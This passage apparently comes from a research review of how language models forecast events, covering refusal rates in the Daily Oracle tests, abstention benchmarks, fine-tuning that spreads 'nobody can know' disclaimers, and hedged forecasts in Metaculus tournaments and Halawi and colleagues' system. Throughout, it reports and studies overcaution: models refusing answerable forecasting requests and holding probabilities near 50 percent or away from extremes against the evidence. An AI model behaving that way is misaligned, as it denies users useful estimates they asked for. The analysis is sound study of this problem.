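2. They wrote two true/false questions per article, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no", and two multiple-choice questions.
3. They made up three wrong options for each multiple-choice question.
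4. They gave each question 0 to 2 points on each of seven criteria, such as whether the answer was unknown before the article came out. Questions needed at least 13 of the 14 points to stay in.

The tests used 31,510 questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024. One question was whether a committee of the US House of Representatives would vote unanimously by March 2024 to advance a bill that could ban TikTok. The committee did so.

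This method supplies the outcome along with the question, so researchers can score forecasts immediately. However, some questions may not be real forecasting questions. When four people checked a sample, they agreed barely more often than chance on whether the answer was unknown in advance.

The models had to pick an answer rather than state a probability. The prompt asked for a definite answer and told them to avoid replies like "I cannot predict the future". Dai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong so that every model was scored on the same questions, and because a refusal doesn't help someone who wants a prediction.

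This rule makes refusing worse than guessing, since random guessing gets about half of the true/false questions right. The format also doesn't let a model with no idea of the outcome answer "50 percent", which would be honest. Some of the refusals may therefore come from models that would have given a mid-range number if allowed.

### Which models refused

The table shows refusal rates for models given no news articles, and their accuracy on true/false questions about the first and last years.

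| Model | Refusals, true/false | Refusals, multiple choice | Accuracy, 2020 | Accuracy, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | about 10–30% | 1.5–8% | 58% | 36% |
| Mistral-7B | about 10–30% | 1.5–8% | 58% | 41% |
| Qwen-2-7B | under 5% | under 2% | 62% | 53% |
| Gemma-2-2B | under 5% | under 2% | 59% | 56% |
| Llama-3-8B | near zero | under 1% | 65% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 | near zero | under 1% | 63% | 56% |
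| GPT-4 | near zero | under 1% | 70% | 57% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | near zero | under 1% | 81% | 64% |

Only two of the eight models refused often, both made by the French company Mistral AI. Their accuracy on true/false questions fell below the 50 percent expected from guessing, which Dai and colleagues attribute to the refusals.

Mixtral refused to answer 14 to 28 percent of these questions, and the rate rose over the period. It got 36 percent of all the 2024 questions right. Even if it refused 28 percent of them, it was right on only 0.36 / 0.72, or 50 percent, of those it answered, which is no better than a coin toss. A lower refusal rate would put that figure below 50. For 2020, when it got 58 percent of all questions right, even the lowest refusal rate of 14 percent gives 0.58 / 0.86, or 67 percent. So refusals don't account for the whole decline, and Mixtral did get worse at predicting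 later events.

In spring 2023, the model family that includes GPT-3.5 refused every direct request to forecast inflation. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 used in this test almost always answered. The two tests used different prompts as well as different versions, so either could explain the change.

### Trained caution or missing information

Dai and colleagues offer two explanations for the refusals. Post-training may discourage models from giving uncertain answers, or the models may lack the information they need.

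Missing information may explain the refusals, because Mixtral refused less often when it received news articles. Its refusal rate fell from 14–28 percent to 3–15 percent with up to five related articles from before the outcome, and to 0.5–4.2 percent with the article that contained the answer. The rise in refusals over the years also fits this explanation, because later events were less likely to be in the training data.

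But an article changes the task as well as adding facts. A question that comes with a news story looks like a reading exercise, which a model may be more likely to answer than a request for a prediction. Giving Mixtral unrelated articles of the same length would show how much of the drop came from the information itself.

Missing information can't fully explain the refusals, because GPT-3.5 had less information than most models and hardly ever refused. Its training data ended in September 2021, so questions about the following 39 months were real forecasts for it. It was right on only 56 percent of the true/false questions about 2024, so it was often close to guessing.

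Mixtral also refused at least 14 percent of questions about the earliest events, from 2020, although they were about three years old when Mistral AI released the model. Mixtral may never have learned those stories. It may also have reacted to the future tense, since the questions kept their original wording, with phrases such as "Will the committee vote".

Other tests also suggest that post-training matters a great deal. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests models with questions about events after their training data ended. No model could know the answers, but Google's Gemma 3-4B refused 13 percent of the time and Google's Gemini 2.5-Flash refused 99 percent. Refusing is the right response here, since the user wants a fact rather than a forecast.

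How often a model refuses can also change between versions. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash never refused when asked to supply a fact, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more often on questions that seemed harder. When models refused, they often gave the year of the event as the reason, but not consistently.

The clearest evidence comes from a test that removed most refusals without adding any facts about the events. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for the probability that statements from the prediction site Manifold Markets were true. Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B at first refused 22.6 percent of the items, all of them politically sensitive. Douven then added a short neutral message describing the task as an academic exercise in calibration, and the model answered most of the items it had refused.

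Information and post-training probably both affect whether a model declines to predict. Information affects how unsure the model is, and post-training affects how unsure it has to be before it declines. That would explain why news articles helped Mixtral so much and why GPT-3.5 didn't need them.

Developers may also have restricted certain subjects on purpose. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) reports that some models declined to give percentages for the 2024 US presidential election, and suggests that their developers wanted to prevent misleading predictions. This is a reasonable guess for elections, but Claude 3 Haiku refused a question about Kamala Harris and answered the one about Donald Trump. A deliberate rule would presumably have covered both candidates, so such a rule probably doesn't fully explain the refusals.

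### Datasets in which "nobody knows" is the right answer

Some researchers have built training and test questions that reward the reply Dai and colleagues marked as wrong. For *Knowledge of Knowledge* (2023), Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues collected 3,437 questions without a definite answer and matched them with 3,447 ordinary ones. The first group includes 659 "Future Unknown" questions, which they define as "questions about the future we cannot know", such as "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?"

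*Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (2024) has a similar class of "Futuristic Questions". *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models stick to the text they are given, treats refusal as the correct response to an item that gives last quarter's sales as $10 million and asks for next quarter's.

Under these labels, a question with no certain answer counts as having no useful answer. Nobody can confidently name the best stock of the next decade, but a forecaster could still say which companies have a better chance than others. Last quarter's sales of $10 million are a good basis for a rough forecast of the next quarter's, though a model that must report only what a document contains has a reason to decline.

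*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of this kind, including the "Future Unknown" questions, to test whether models decline to answer when they should. When asked which country will host the 2050 Olympics, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 replied that the host had not been chosen yet, which counted as correct. Kirichenko and colleagues left out questions about hypothetical situations because speculating might be a good response to them. It might also be a good response to many questions about the future.

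The test's definition of abstaining also covers some answers with caveats. The model that graded the replies was told that an answer without disclaimers is not an abstention, but that an approximate answer with a disclaimer sometimes is. Geoffrey Hinton's "10 to 20 percent", with his warning that it is a wild guess, could therefore count as an abstention, so a high score on this test doesn't show that a model withholds estimates.

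### How such data could teach the disclaimer

Supervised fine-tuning is the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate sample replies. The same weights handle every question, so training a model to give a reply to one question also makes it more likely to give that reply to similar questions.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, write this effect roughly as

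ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here x is a question in the training data, y is its reply, and x′ is another question. The left side is the change in the probability that the model replies y to x′, and K measures how similarly the model treats the two questions. If a developer trains a model to answer the question about stocks with "nobody can know", the model could give the same reply to a question about AI in 2035.

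In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Partway through training, the model's probability of refusing a harmless request to describe how a hurricane forms reached about 10 percent. Refusals could plausibly spread in a similar way from unanswerable questions to answerable forecasts, but the experiment didn't test forecasts.

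Amayuelas and colleagues came closer by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 2 models on their own questions. The models learned to reply to questions without a definite answer with "The question may be unknown because", followed by a reason. The researchers then checked replies for phrases such as "It is difficult to predict" and calculated an F1 score, which is 1 if a model expresses uncertainty about all the questions without a definite answer and none of the others.

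| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Known questions right, before | Known questions right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, chat | 0.55 | 0.79 | 33% | 22% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 0.74 | 0.74 | 30% | 21% |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.51 | 0.74 | 15% | 24% |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 0.56 | 0.69 | 25% | 21% |

Three of the four models got better at telling the two kinds of question apart, and the base models needed only about 256 examples to improve. But three of the four also answered fewer ordinary questions correctly, possibly because they had begun to express doubt about those too. In a separate test on multiple-choice exam questions, 11 percent of the 7B chat model's replies closely matched a stock phrase of uncertainty, up from 7 percent.

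This shows that a few hundred examples can teach a small model to say that a question has no known answer. Nobody in the experiment asked for a probability, so we don't know whether the trained model would refuse to give one. The results also combine questions about the future with five other kinds, such as questions with false assumptions.

The fine-tuning experiments by Amayuelas and colleagues also don't show where commercial chatbots got their disclaimers. Before this fine-tuning, the chat versions of Llama 2 did better than the base versions, and the researchers guessed that Meta's RLHF data might contain similar questions. Their dataset came out in May 2023, too late to explain why ChatGPT was already refusing to forecast inflation that spring.

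The link is firmer for Tülu 3, the openly documented assistant that Lambert compared with a base model. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, its post-training data include the training half of CoCoNot, a dataset from *The Art of Saying No* by Faeze Brahman and colleagues (2024). CoCoNot consists of requests that a model should not comply with, including questions with unknown answers. Nobody has measured how these data affected Tülu 3's forecasts. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with the unknown-answer questions and one without, and then give both the Daily Oracle questions.

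Kirichenko and colleagues measured how often Tülu 3 abstained on unanswerable questions of all kinds after each stage of training. For the version with 70 billion parameters, the average rate rose from 49 percent in the base model to 57 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 67 percent after training on human preferences. Part of the rise may come from training on the CoCoNot dataset, since the test includes questions from it.

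A final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, lowered the average slightly to 66 percent. Training models to reason at length had a much larger effect, lowering abstention from 66 to 46 percent of the questions for Llama 3.3 and from 71 to 43 percent for Qwen 2.5. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding definite answers makes models answer even when they shouldn't. The same change could help users who want a forecast, and it may be one reason newer models refuse less.

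### Missing numbers that were not refusals

Douven's study also shows that counting missing numbers can be badly misleading. The prompt asked each model to think briefly and then end with the word "PROBABILITY" and a number between 0 and 1. At first, Gemini Flash gave no readable probability on 88 percent of the items, and Gemini Pro gave none on 66 percent.

Douven traced the missing numbers to the free-form layout of the replies, and one follow-up message asking for the number in the right format recovered most of them. The 512-token limit may also have cut some replies off before the last line. Counting replies with missing numbers as refusals would have made Gemini Flash look far more reluctant than LLaMA 3.1 8B, which really had refused.

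Mistral 7B, from the model family that refused many Daily Oracle questions, left out the label on 46 percent of items, but Douven eventually got a valid number for every item. Asking for a probability may have helped by letting the model express doubt, but Douven also allowed retries and used different questions.

After all the retries, only 12 of 3,120 requests in Douven's main set, or 0.4 percent, had no usable number. Five of these requests went to Gemini Pro and three to Claude Opus 4.6. Rates this low are typical of recent studies that require a number, including Kauk's. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), models forecast the results of AI training runs, and 40 of 14,278 forecasts were invalid. A stricter check would also have rejected 735 usable forecasts from Claude Opus 5 because a field for the model's reasoning was missing or badly formatted.

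Researchers also disagree about how to handle missing answers. *SocietyBench* (2026) leaves a question out of a model's main score if three retries produce no readable answer. *OracleProto* (2026) puts refusals and formatting failures in one category, separate from wrong answers. This is fairer to the model but doesn't show how many were refusals.

The way refusals are counted can decide which model looks better. Suppose one model refuses 20 of 100 true/false questions and gets 56 of the remaining 80 right, while a second model answers all 100 and gets 62 right. The first model leads by 70% to 62% if refusals are excluded, but trails by 56% to 62% if they count as wrong answers.

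| Treatment of refusals | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 56% | 62% |
| Leave out | 70% | 62% |
| Replace with coin tosses | 66% | 62% |

Leaving refusals out of an accuracy score favors a model that declines the hardest questions, but counting them as wrong penalizes a model for declining when it has no basis for an answer. Dai and colleagues calculated accuracy both ways, and the models' accuracy declined over time with either method.

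## GPT-4 in a forecasting tournament and the pull of 50 percent

Dai and colleagues made models choose between "true" and "false", so the models could not answer 50 percent. In the first direct test of midpoint clustering, Schoenegger and Park entered GPT-4 in a human forecasting tournament in the summer of 2023. GPT-4 could give probabilities, including 50 percent, and they checked whether its forecasts clustered near that value.

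### A tournament with 843 people

The tournament ran on Metaculus from July to early October 2023 and had 843 participants. Schoenegger and Park used the 23 yes-or-no questions among its 51, such as whether India's Chandrayaan-3 mission would land a rover on the Moon. They started a new chat for each question, with the superforecaster prompt followed by Metaculus' background notes and the exact conditions for a "yes".

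GPT-4 consistently gave explicit probabilities when assigned the role of a superforecaster, and if it gave a range, Schoenegger and Park used the midpoint. They compared each forecast with the median human forecast at the end of the same day, so later revisions gave the humans no advantage. The median typically came from 37 people.

| | GPT-4 | Human crowd | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
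| Forecasts on the right side of 50% | 16 of 23 | 22 of 23 | none |

The crowd did significantly better than both GPT-4 and 0.25, the score for answering 50 percent on every question. GPT-4's score did not differ significantly from 0.25 (p = 0.23). About 23 percent of the time, a forecaster with no real advantage over always answering 50 percent would score at least as far from 0.25 as GPT-4 did.

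### Scoring 0.25 without saying 50 percent

It would be easy to conclude that GPT-4 was in effect answering 50 percent, but very different forecasts can produce the same score. Suppose someone gives 20 events an 80 percent chance, and 13 of them happen. The same person gives 20 other events a 20 percent chance, and 7 of those happen. The penalty is 0.04 on 26 questions and 0.64 on the other 14:

(26 × 0.04 + 14 × 0.64) / 40 = 0.25

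Every forecast is 30 points away from 50 percent, and 65 percent of them are on the right side. They still score exactly the same as answering 50 percent every time.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, use a formula that explains this. Allan Murphy published it in 1973:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and is 0.25 when half of them do. Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the frequency in each group of forecasts and the overall frequency.

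In the example, the calibration error is (0.80 − 0.65)² = 0.0225 and the resolution is (0.65 − 0.50)² = 0.0225. The forecaster has some skill, but overconfidence cancels it out exactly. Someone who always says 50 percent scores zero on both. Overconfidence also hurt some early models' scores. Lu notes that models at the level of GPT-3 tended to score worse than 0.25 because they preferred very high and very low numbers.

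### Testing for a pull toward the middle

Schoenegger and Park suspected that RLHF might have made GPT-4 cautious and pulled its forecasts toward 50 percent. To test this, they compared the spread of its forecasts with the crowd's. The spread relative to the midpoint was 42 percent for GPT-4 and 58 percent for the crowd, which is consistent with dividing standard deviations of about 21 and 29 percentage points by 50.

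GPT-4's forecasts therefore varied less, as the theory predicts. But the difference was not significant under Levene's test, which checks whether two groups differ in spread (F = 0.54, p = 0.47). Schoenegger and Park concluded that their data did not support the theory.

With only 23 forecasts each from GPT-4 and the crowd, the data were unlikely to show that GPT-4's forecasts varied less unless the difference was large. A standard test of two variances needs one standard deviation to be about 1.5 times the other, and here the ratio was 1.4. If the true ratio is 1.4, the test would detect the difference only about 30 percent of the time with 23 questions, and raising that to 80 percent would take about 80 questions. These figures are rough because they assume bell-shaped distributions. Schoenegger and Park's test also treated the 46 forecasts as unrelated, although they came in pairs about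 the same event. Checking which forecast in each pair was closer to 50 percent would have made better use of the data.

Even a significant difference would not have shown that GPT-4 was hedging. The human forecasters could follow the news, while GPT-4 had only its prompt and its older training data. A forecaster with less evidence should stay closer to 50 percent, whether or not it was trained with RLHF.

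A more telling question is whether GPT-4's forecasts were too close to 50 percent given how often they were right. Let d be a forecast's distance from 50 percent as a fraction, positive if the forecast is on the side of the actual outcome and negative if it is on the other side. The Brier score for one question is then

(0.5 − d)² = 0.25 − d + d²

The published scores and spreads allow a rough reconstruction of the averages. GPT-4's forecasts leaned toward the right answer by about 10 percentage points on average, and the crowd's by about 27. Now suppose someone multiplies every distance by a factor k. The average score becomes

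0.25 − k × (average d) + k² × (average d²)

This is lowest when k equals the average d divided by twice the average d². For GPT-4, k is 0.098 / 0.097, or about 1.0, so moving its forecasts away from 50 percent would not have helped. For the crowd, k is about 1.45, which means the crowd hedged on these questions and would have scored better with bolder forecasts.

This doesn't rule out that GPT-4 hedges in general. With only 23 questions, its best factor could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2, which would mean its forecasts were far too extreme, to about 1.9, which would mean they were far too close to 50 percent.

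The comparison with people is also weak evidence about the effect of RLHF, because measuring that effect would require testing a model before and after post-training. Cho and Koshiyama (2026) did this for 11 pairs of models in *OptimismBench*, but they measured optimism rather than distance from 50 percent. Post-training made Alibaba's Qwen models less optimistic and Meta's Llama models more optimistic.

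### How many questions it takes

GPT-4's scores had a standard deviation of 0.18 across the 23 questions, so its average has a standard error of 0.18 / √23, or about 0.04, and a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.12 to 0.28. That interval includes both 0.25 and the 0.135 that o3 achieved on Lu's questions. If GPT-4's true average was 0.20, an experiment of this size would detect an advantage over 0.25 only about one time in four. An experiment with about 100 questions would detect it 80 percent of the time. The gap of 0.13 between GPT-4 and the crowd was large enough to detect with only 23 questions.

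In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) repeated the exercise in the next tournament, with 31 yes-or-no questions, 12 models and nearly the same prompt. GPT-4 scored 0.15 and the human crowd 0.19. The median forecast of all 12 models scored 0.20, the same as GPT-4 had in the first tournament. This time the advantage over 0.25 was significant (p = 0.026), because there were eight more questions and the scores varied less from one question to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.12.

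The human crowd's score went from 0.07 in the first tournament to 0.19 in the second, probably because the second set of questions was harder. For the same reason, the change in GPT-4's score from 0.20 to 0.15 doesn't measure how much it improved.

The 12 models' forecasts did not cluster around 50 percent either. The 1,007 forecasts ranged from 0.1 to 99.5 percent, with a median of 60 and a mean of 57, although only 14 of the 31 events (45 percent) happened. The paper compares this lean toward "yes" to people's tendency to agree with statements they are given. Overstating the chance of a "yes" by 12 points on average adds 0.12², or about 0.015, to the Brier score.

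Smaller differences take far more questions to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that it takes about 350 questions to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an advantage of 0.02 over market prices, and about four times as many for an advantage of 0.01. Lu cites a simulated 50-question tournament in which a forecaster with random errors beat a perfect one 24 percent of the time.

By 2026 researchers had large enough question sets. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models on up to 1,502 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved on or after June 30, 2025. The models saw only the question and scored between 0.183 and 0.192. The baseline was stricter than 0.25: giving every event a probability equal to the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored about 0.216. All four models beat this significantly, by 0.024 to 0.033.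 Three of them had training cutoffs after June 2025, so they may have known some of the outcomes, but Opus 4.1, whose estimated cutoff was March 2025, had the largest advantage. GPT-4's advantage of 0.05 in 2023 was larger, but with 23 questions it could have been luck.

Li and colleagues write that the Claude models converged on "the same hedged predictions" on these questions. Hedging here means staying near the overall frequency of "yes", which was almost 20 points away from 50 percent in this sample. The Opus models had a calibration error of 0.012 and a resolution of 0.034. Perfect calibration would have improved their score only from 0.193 to 0.181. Their larger weakness was distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

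Professional forecasters had the same advantage over the top bot in one of Metaculus's tournaments for AI forecasters. Metaculus found that both were well calibrated, but the professionals were more accurate because they gave higher probabilities to events that happened and lower ones to events that did not.

### Prompts that made forecasts bolder

If models stay near 50 percent out of caution, a different prompt might shift their forecasts. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts, none of which included any news, on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model received 100 yes-or-no questions with every prompt, for a total of 3,800 requests per model. The control prompt just asked for a probability between 0 and 100 percent, and the other 37 added an instruction or reworded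 the request.

The median and most common forecasts were both close to 50 percent for every model. Some of this was probably justified. Forecasts were closer to 50 percent on questions from financial and statistical databases, such as whether a French weather station would record a higher average temperature on December 15, 2024 than on December 8. Without a weather report, 50 percent is a sensible answer to that question.

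The table shows the forecasts' average distance from 50 percent and the change in Brier score from the control prompt. A positive change means worse forecasts.

| Instruction | Average distance from 50% | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a prior probability and update it with each piece of information ("Bayesian Reasoning") | 19.9 points | +0.030 |
| Write five candidate answers, evaluate them and select one ("Propose-Evaluate-Select") | 17.5 | +0.033 |
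| Reason step by step ("Chain of Thought") | 17.2 | −0.011 |
| Act as a superforecaster | 17.1 | −0.001 |
| Earn a larger tip for a more extreme forecast | 16.0 | +0.006 |
| Begin with the historical frequency of similar events | 15.9 | −0.011 |
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would end in a "yes" | 15.2 | −0.014 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 13.7 | 0.000 |
| Control | 13.4 | |
| Ignore initial values and assumptions | 11.9 | +0.001 |

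Prompts that produced bolder forecasts did not reliably improve accuracy. In the main analysis, only Bayesian Reasoning and Propose-Evaluate-Select differed significantly in accuracy from the control, and both made forecasts worse. Chain of Thought made forecasts almost as bold as Propose-Evaluate-Select did, without harming accuracy. In a simpler analysis, three prompts brought small but significant improvements, including the two that asked about similar events, which were not among the prompts with the boldest forecasts.

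Across all 37 prompts, the correlation between the average distance from 50 percent and the change in Brier score is about 0.36, so prompts that produced forecasts further from 50 percent tended to do somewhat worse. The two harmful prompts account for this. Without them, the correlation is about −0.10, close to zero.

The prompt with the tip is a useful test of whether models hold back extreme forecasts. It promised $100 for a forecast of 0 or 100 percent, falling to nothing for a forecast of 50. Forecasts moved only 2.6 points further from 50 percent, less than when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The warning against overconfidence had almost no effect. So simple encouragement or discouragement changed the numbers very little, although the tip may not have worked as a real incentive, since a model has no use for money.

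In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues tried 18 longer prompts and added two reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. No prompt significantly improved accuracy in the main analysis. One prompt, written by an experienced human forecaster, significantly reduced it. That prompt asked the model to express its forecast as odds and then reconsider them under several imagined developments. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reached a similar conclusion from several seasons of tournaments for AI forecasters, where the choice of model mattered most and prompting alone could not bring a weaker model up to the level of the best.

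### Permission to give no forecast

Refusals were rare in the first experiment with 38 prompts. GPT-4o gave no forecast for 4.32 percent of requests, Claude 3.5 Haiku for 3.16 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 2.79 percent and Llama 3.1 405B for 0.76 percent. Of the 419 missing forecasts, 38 percent came from a single prompt with the instruction to reply "No forecast given" if the models thought they could not forecast the question for any reason.

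That prompt accounted for only 400 of the 15,200 requests, so the share understates its effect. About 159 of those 400, or 40 percent, produced no forecast, compared with about 1.8 percent of requests using the other 37 prompts. The same models, given the same questions, were more than 20 times as likely to withhold a number when the instructions allowed it. The low refusal rates in studies that require a number, including Kauk's, may therefore reflect the instructions more than the models' willingness to forecast.

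The models may have used the option to abstain sensibly, by skipping questions on which they had no useful forecast to give. The forecasts they still gave averaged 14.7 points from 50 percent, compared with 13.4 for the control prompt. If the option didn't change those forecasts, the skipped questions would otherwise have received forecasts about 11.5 points from 50 percent, only slightly more cautious than usual. On the questions they answered, the models were no more accurate than with the control prompt. Comparing the control prompt's scores on the skipped questions with its scores on the rest would test more directly whether the models skipped the right ones.

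A model without permission to abstain can still avoid taking a position by answering 50 percent. Cho and Koshiyama gave 16 models short scenarios, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked separately for the chance of success and the chance of failure. The two answers should add up to 100. A model that always answers 50 would pass this test whatever the scenario, so they treated answers of exactly 50 as refusals and excluded them from their main results. These answers made up 2 to 30 percent of responses, depending on the model.

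Those percentages overstate evasion, because some of the 50s must be sincere. Cho and Koshiyama wrote the scenarios to be ambiguous, with reasonable estimates anywhere from 20 to 80 percent, and told the models that 50 means "equally likely and unlikely". A model that answered 50 and stayed there after both good and bad news would probably be avoiding the question. When the researchers added a sentence of good or bad news to a scenario, answers to the two versions differed by an average of about 20 points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Claude Sonnet.

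## A fine-tuned forecaster that avoided low probabilities

A model can also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 100 percent, for example by saying 20 percent when the evidence supports 1 percent. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported this habit in a forecasting system they had built around GPT-4. They suspected that safety training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful answers, had made the system hedge. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones they used, but their explanation could apply to any assistant model.

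### From a question to an averaged forecast

Halawi and colleagues collected yes-or-no questions from five forecasting sites, including Metaculus and Polymarket. They tested the system on 914 questions that opened after June 1, 2023, when its models' training data had already ended. For each question they simulated up to five forecasting dates, and the system could use only news published by the date in question. It worked as follows:

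1. GPT-4 wrote search queries, some of them after breaking the question into smaller ones, and the system ran them on two news services.
2. GPT-3.5 graded the relevance of each article from 1 to 6. The system discarded articles with a grade of 3 or lower, and GPT-3.5 summarized the rest.
3. GPT-4 read the 15 most relevant summaries and made three forecasts, each with different instructions. The best instructions told it to restate the question, rate the reasons for "no" and "yes", choose a first probability, check whether that was too confident or not confident enough, and then give a final number.
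4. An older version of GPT-4, which Halawi and colleagues had fine-tuned on successful forecasts, made three more forecasts without any such instructions.
5. The system averaged the six forecasts, halving the weight of the one furthest from the median.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best model without the system | 0.208 |
| System without news or fine-tuning | 0.206 |
| System with news but no fine-tuning | 0.186 |
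| Full system | 0.179 |
| Human crowd | 0.149 |
| Weighted average of system and crowd | 0.146 |

Most of the improvement came from the news. Fine-tuning improved the score by only 0.007. The crowd was still ahead by 0.030, about as much as the whole system had gained over the best model alone.

### Training examples that stayed close to the crowd

To get examples for the fine-tuning, Halawi and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 write 73,632 forecasts, with reasoning, on older questions. They kept only forecasts with a better Brier score than the crowd's. This rule alone would favor overconfident forecasts that happened to be right. If the crowd gives an event a 60 percent chance, a forecast of 100 percent beats the crowd whenever the event happens.

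They therefore dropped any forecast more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's, and averaged each remaining forecast with the crowd's to set the probability the model would learn to give. This left 13,253 forecasts, and the researchers trained GPT-4 on the most recent 6,000.

These safeguards could also have taught the model to be timid. Suppose the crowd says 30 percent and the event doesn't happen. A forecast of 5 percent was much better than the crowd's, but the filter drops it for being 25 points away. The lowest forecast that survives is 15 percent, and the model learns to say

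(15 + 30) / 2 = 22.5 percent

The number the model learns is always within 7.5 percentage points of the crowd's forecast. It can be below 5 percent only if the crowd's forecast is below 10 percent.

The rule about beating the crowd also causes a problem with unlikely events. Suppose the crowd gives 100 events a 3 percent chance each, and three of them happen. A model that forecasts 10 percent every time does worse than the crowd on the 97 events that don't happen and better on the three that do. Only those three forecasts enter the training data, so the model is trained on 10 percent forecasts only where the event happened. Forecasts of 1 percent would beat the crowd on the other 97 events and enter the data, but only if the models produced such forecasts.

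Averaging also makes very low forecasts rarer. If five of the six forecasts are 2 percent and the other is 20, the system's answer is 3.5 percent.

Halawi and colleagues did not measure how much any of this restrained the system. Half of its forecasts came from GPT-4 without the fine-tuning, so a simple check would be to see whether the fine-tuned version gave low probabilities less often than the original.

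### Where the system won and lost

Before the final test, the researchers looked for patterns in 840 validation questions, the older questions they had used to choose prompts and settings. When the crowd's forecast was between 30 and 70 percent, the system did much better than the crowd, scoring 0.199 to the crowd's 0.246 (lower is better). That advantage almost disappeared on the test questions, where the system scored 0.238 and the crowd 0.240. Choosing the settings by their results on the validation questions may have made the system look better there than it was.

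The system rarely gave probabilities under 5 percent, though the crowd often did. On validation questions where the crowd was within 5 points of 0 or 100 percent, the system's Brier score was 0.04 worse than the crowd's. If the crowd's forecasts matched the true risks, the system's must typically have been about 20 points off, because an error of 0.2 adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the expected Brier score.

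One of the printed examples, from the fine-tuned GPT-4, has almost exactly that gap. The question was whether Kevin McCarthy, who had just lost his post as Speaker of the US House of Representatives, would resign from the House by November 30, 2023. On the last forecasting date, the model had articles from November 30 stating that he had made no official announcement. The crowd's forecast was 1 percent. The model gave 20 percent, with the explanation that its forecast "should not be excessively confident in either direction". Claude Opus 4.8 gave a similar explanation before estimating a 30 percent chance of AGI. McCarthy did not resign by the deadline, so the model's penalty was 0.04 and the crowd's was 0.0001.

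The fine-tuned model could also be overconfident. It gave a 95 percent chance that the film *Barbie* would earn at least twice as much as *Oppenheimer* on their opening weekend, when the crowd said 73 percent. *Barbie* earned less than twice as much, and the model's penalty was 0.90. The model had mistaken box-office projections in the news for actual results.

### The argument for blaming safety training

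Halawi and colleagues offered their explanation as a hypothesis, in a sentence or two. Spelled out, it needs four claims to be true:

1. The system gave too few low probabilities.
2. The evidence it had justified lower ones.
3. The model recognized this but held back.
4. Safety training was the reason it held back.

The first claim has good support. On the validation questions, events with forecasts near zero happened less often than predicted, and events with forecasts near 100 percent happened more often than predicted.

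The second is plausible. The articles about McCarthy were enough for a forecast well below 20 percent, but in general the crowd may have had information that the news search missed. The researchers noticed that the system fell behind the crowd on later forecasting dates and suggested that it kept hedging as the evidence became decisive. But people following a story closely would also gain an advantage over it as the deadline approached, even if the system didn't hedge.

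As further support, the researchers report that the system's accuracy was 7 percent higher than the crowd's on questions where the crowd was nearly certain, even though its Brier score was worse. Accuracy here means being on the right side of 50 percent, so the system would have been picking the right outcome but giving it too low a probability. The comparison is hard to interpret, because a well-calibrated crowd that is always within 5 points of certainty is right at least 95 percent of the time, and no forecaster could beat it by more than 5 points.

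The fourth claim has the weakest support. Every model in the study had been post-trained, and the researchers later said they hadn't tried a base model. The McCarthy forecast can't settle it either, because it came from the model trained only on examples that were close to the crowd's forecasts.

The researchers saw other signs of caution. Some models answered forecasting questions with "I don't know", which the researchers also tentatively attributed to safety training. They chose one of their prompts because it produced the fewest such replies, an average of 88, compared with 93 to 106 for the alternatives. Another prompt told models to give a number "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES" and to use the base rate if they couldn't answer. But refusals can have other causes, since Mixtral refused far less often after receiving news articles.

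### Holding back or misreading the evidence

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader who had studied combined human and machine forecasts challenged the third claim. The reader argued that if the system was well calibrated, a mid-range forecast might best reflect the information it had. On this view, the McCarthy forecast was a failure of reasoning, because the model didn't account for the fact that news from November 30 left almost no time for a resignation by that date.

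The researchers replied that models avoid extreme probabilities, such as those under 5 percent, even when the evidence supports them, but that this does not necessarily harm calibration. They agreed that the reader had a good point about McCarthy and warned against drawing strong conclusions from their hand-picked examples.

Both sides can be right about calibration. Suppose a model gives 100 events a 10 percent chance each, but fifty of them really have a 2 percent chance and the other fifty an 18 percent chance. About one event in the first group and nine in the second will happen, so the model is perfectly calibrated whether or not it can tell the groups apart. If it can't, 10 percent is the best forecast it can give, with an average Brier score of 0.09 (lower is better). If it can, it could have scored about 0.084 by giving the events in each group their real probability.

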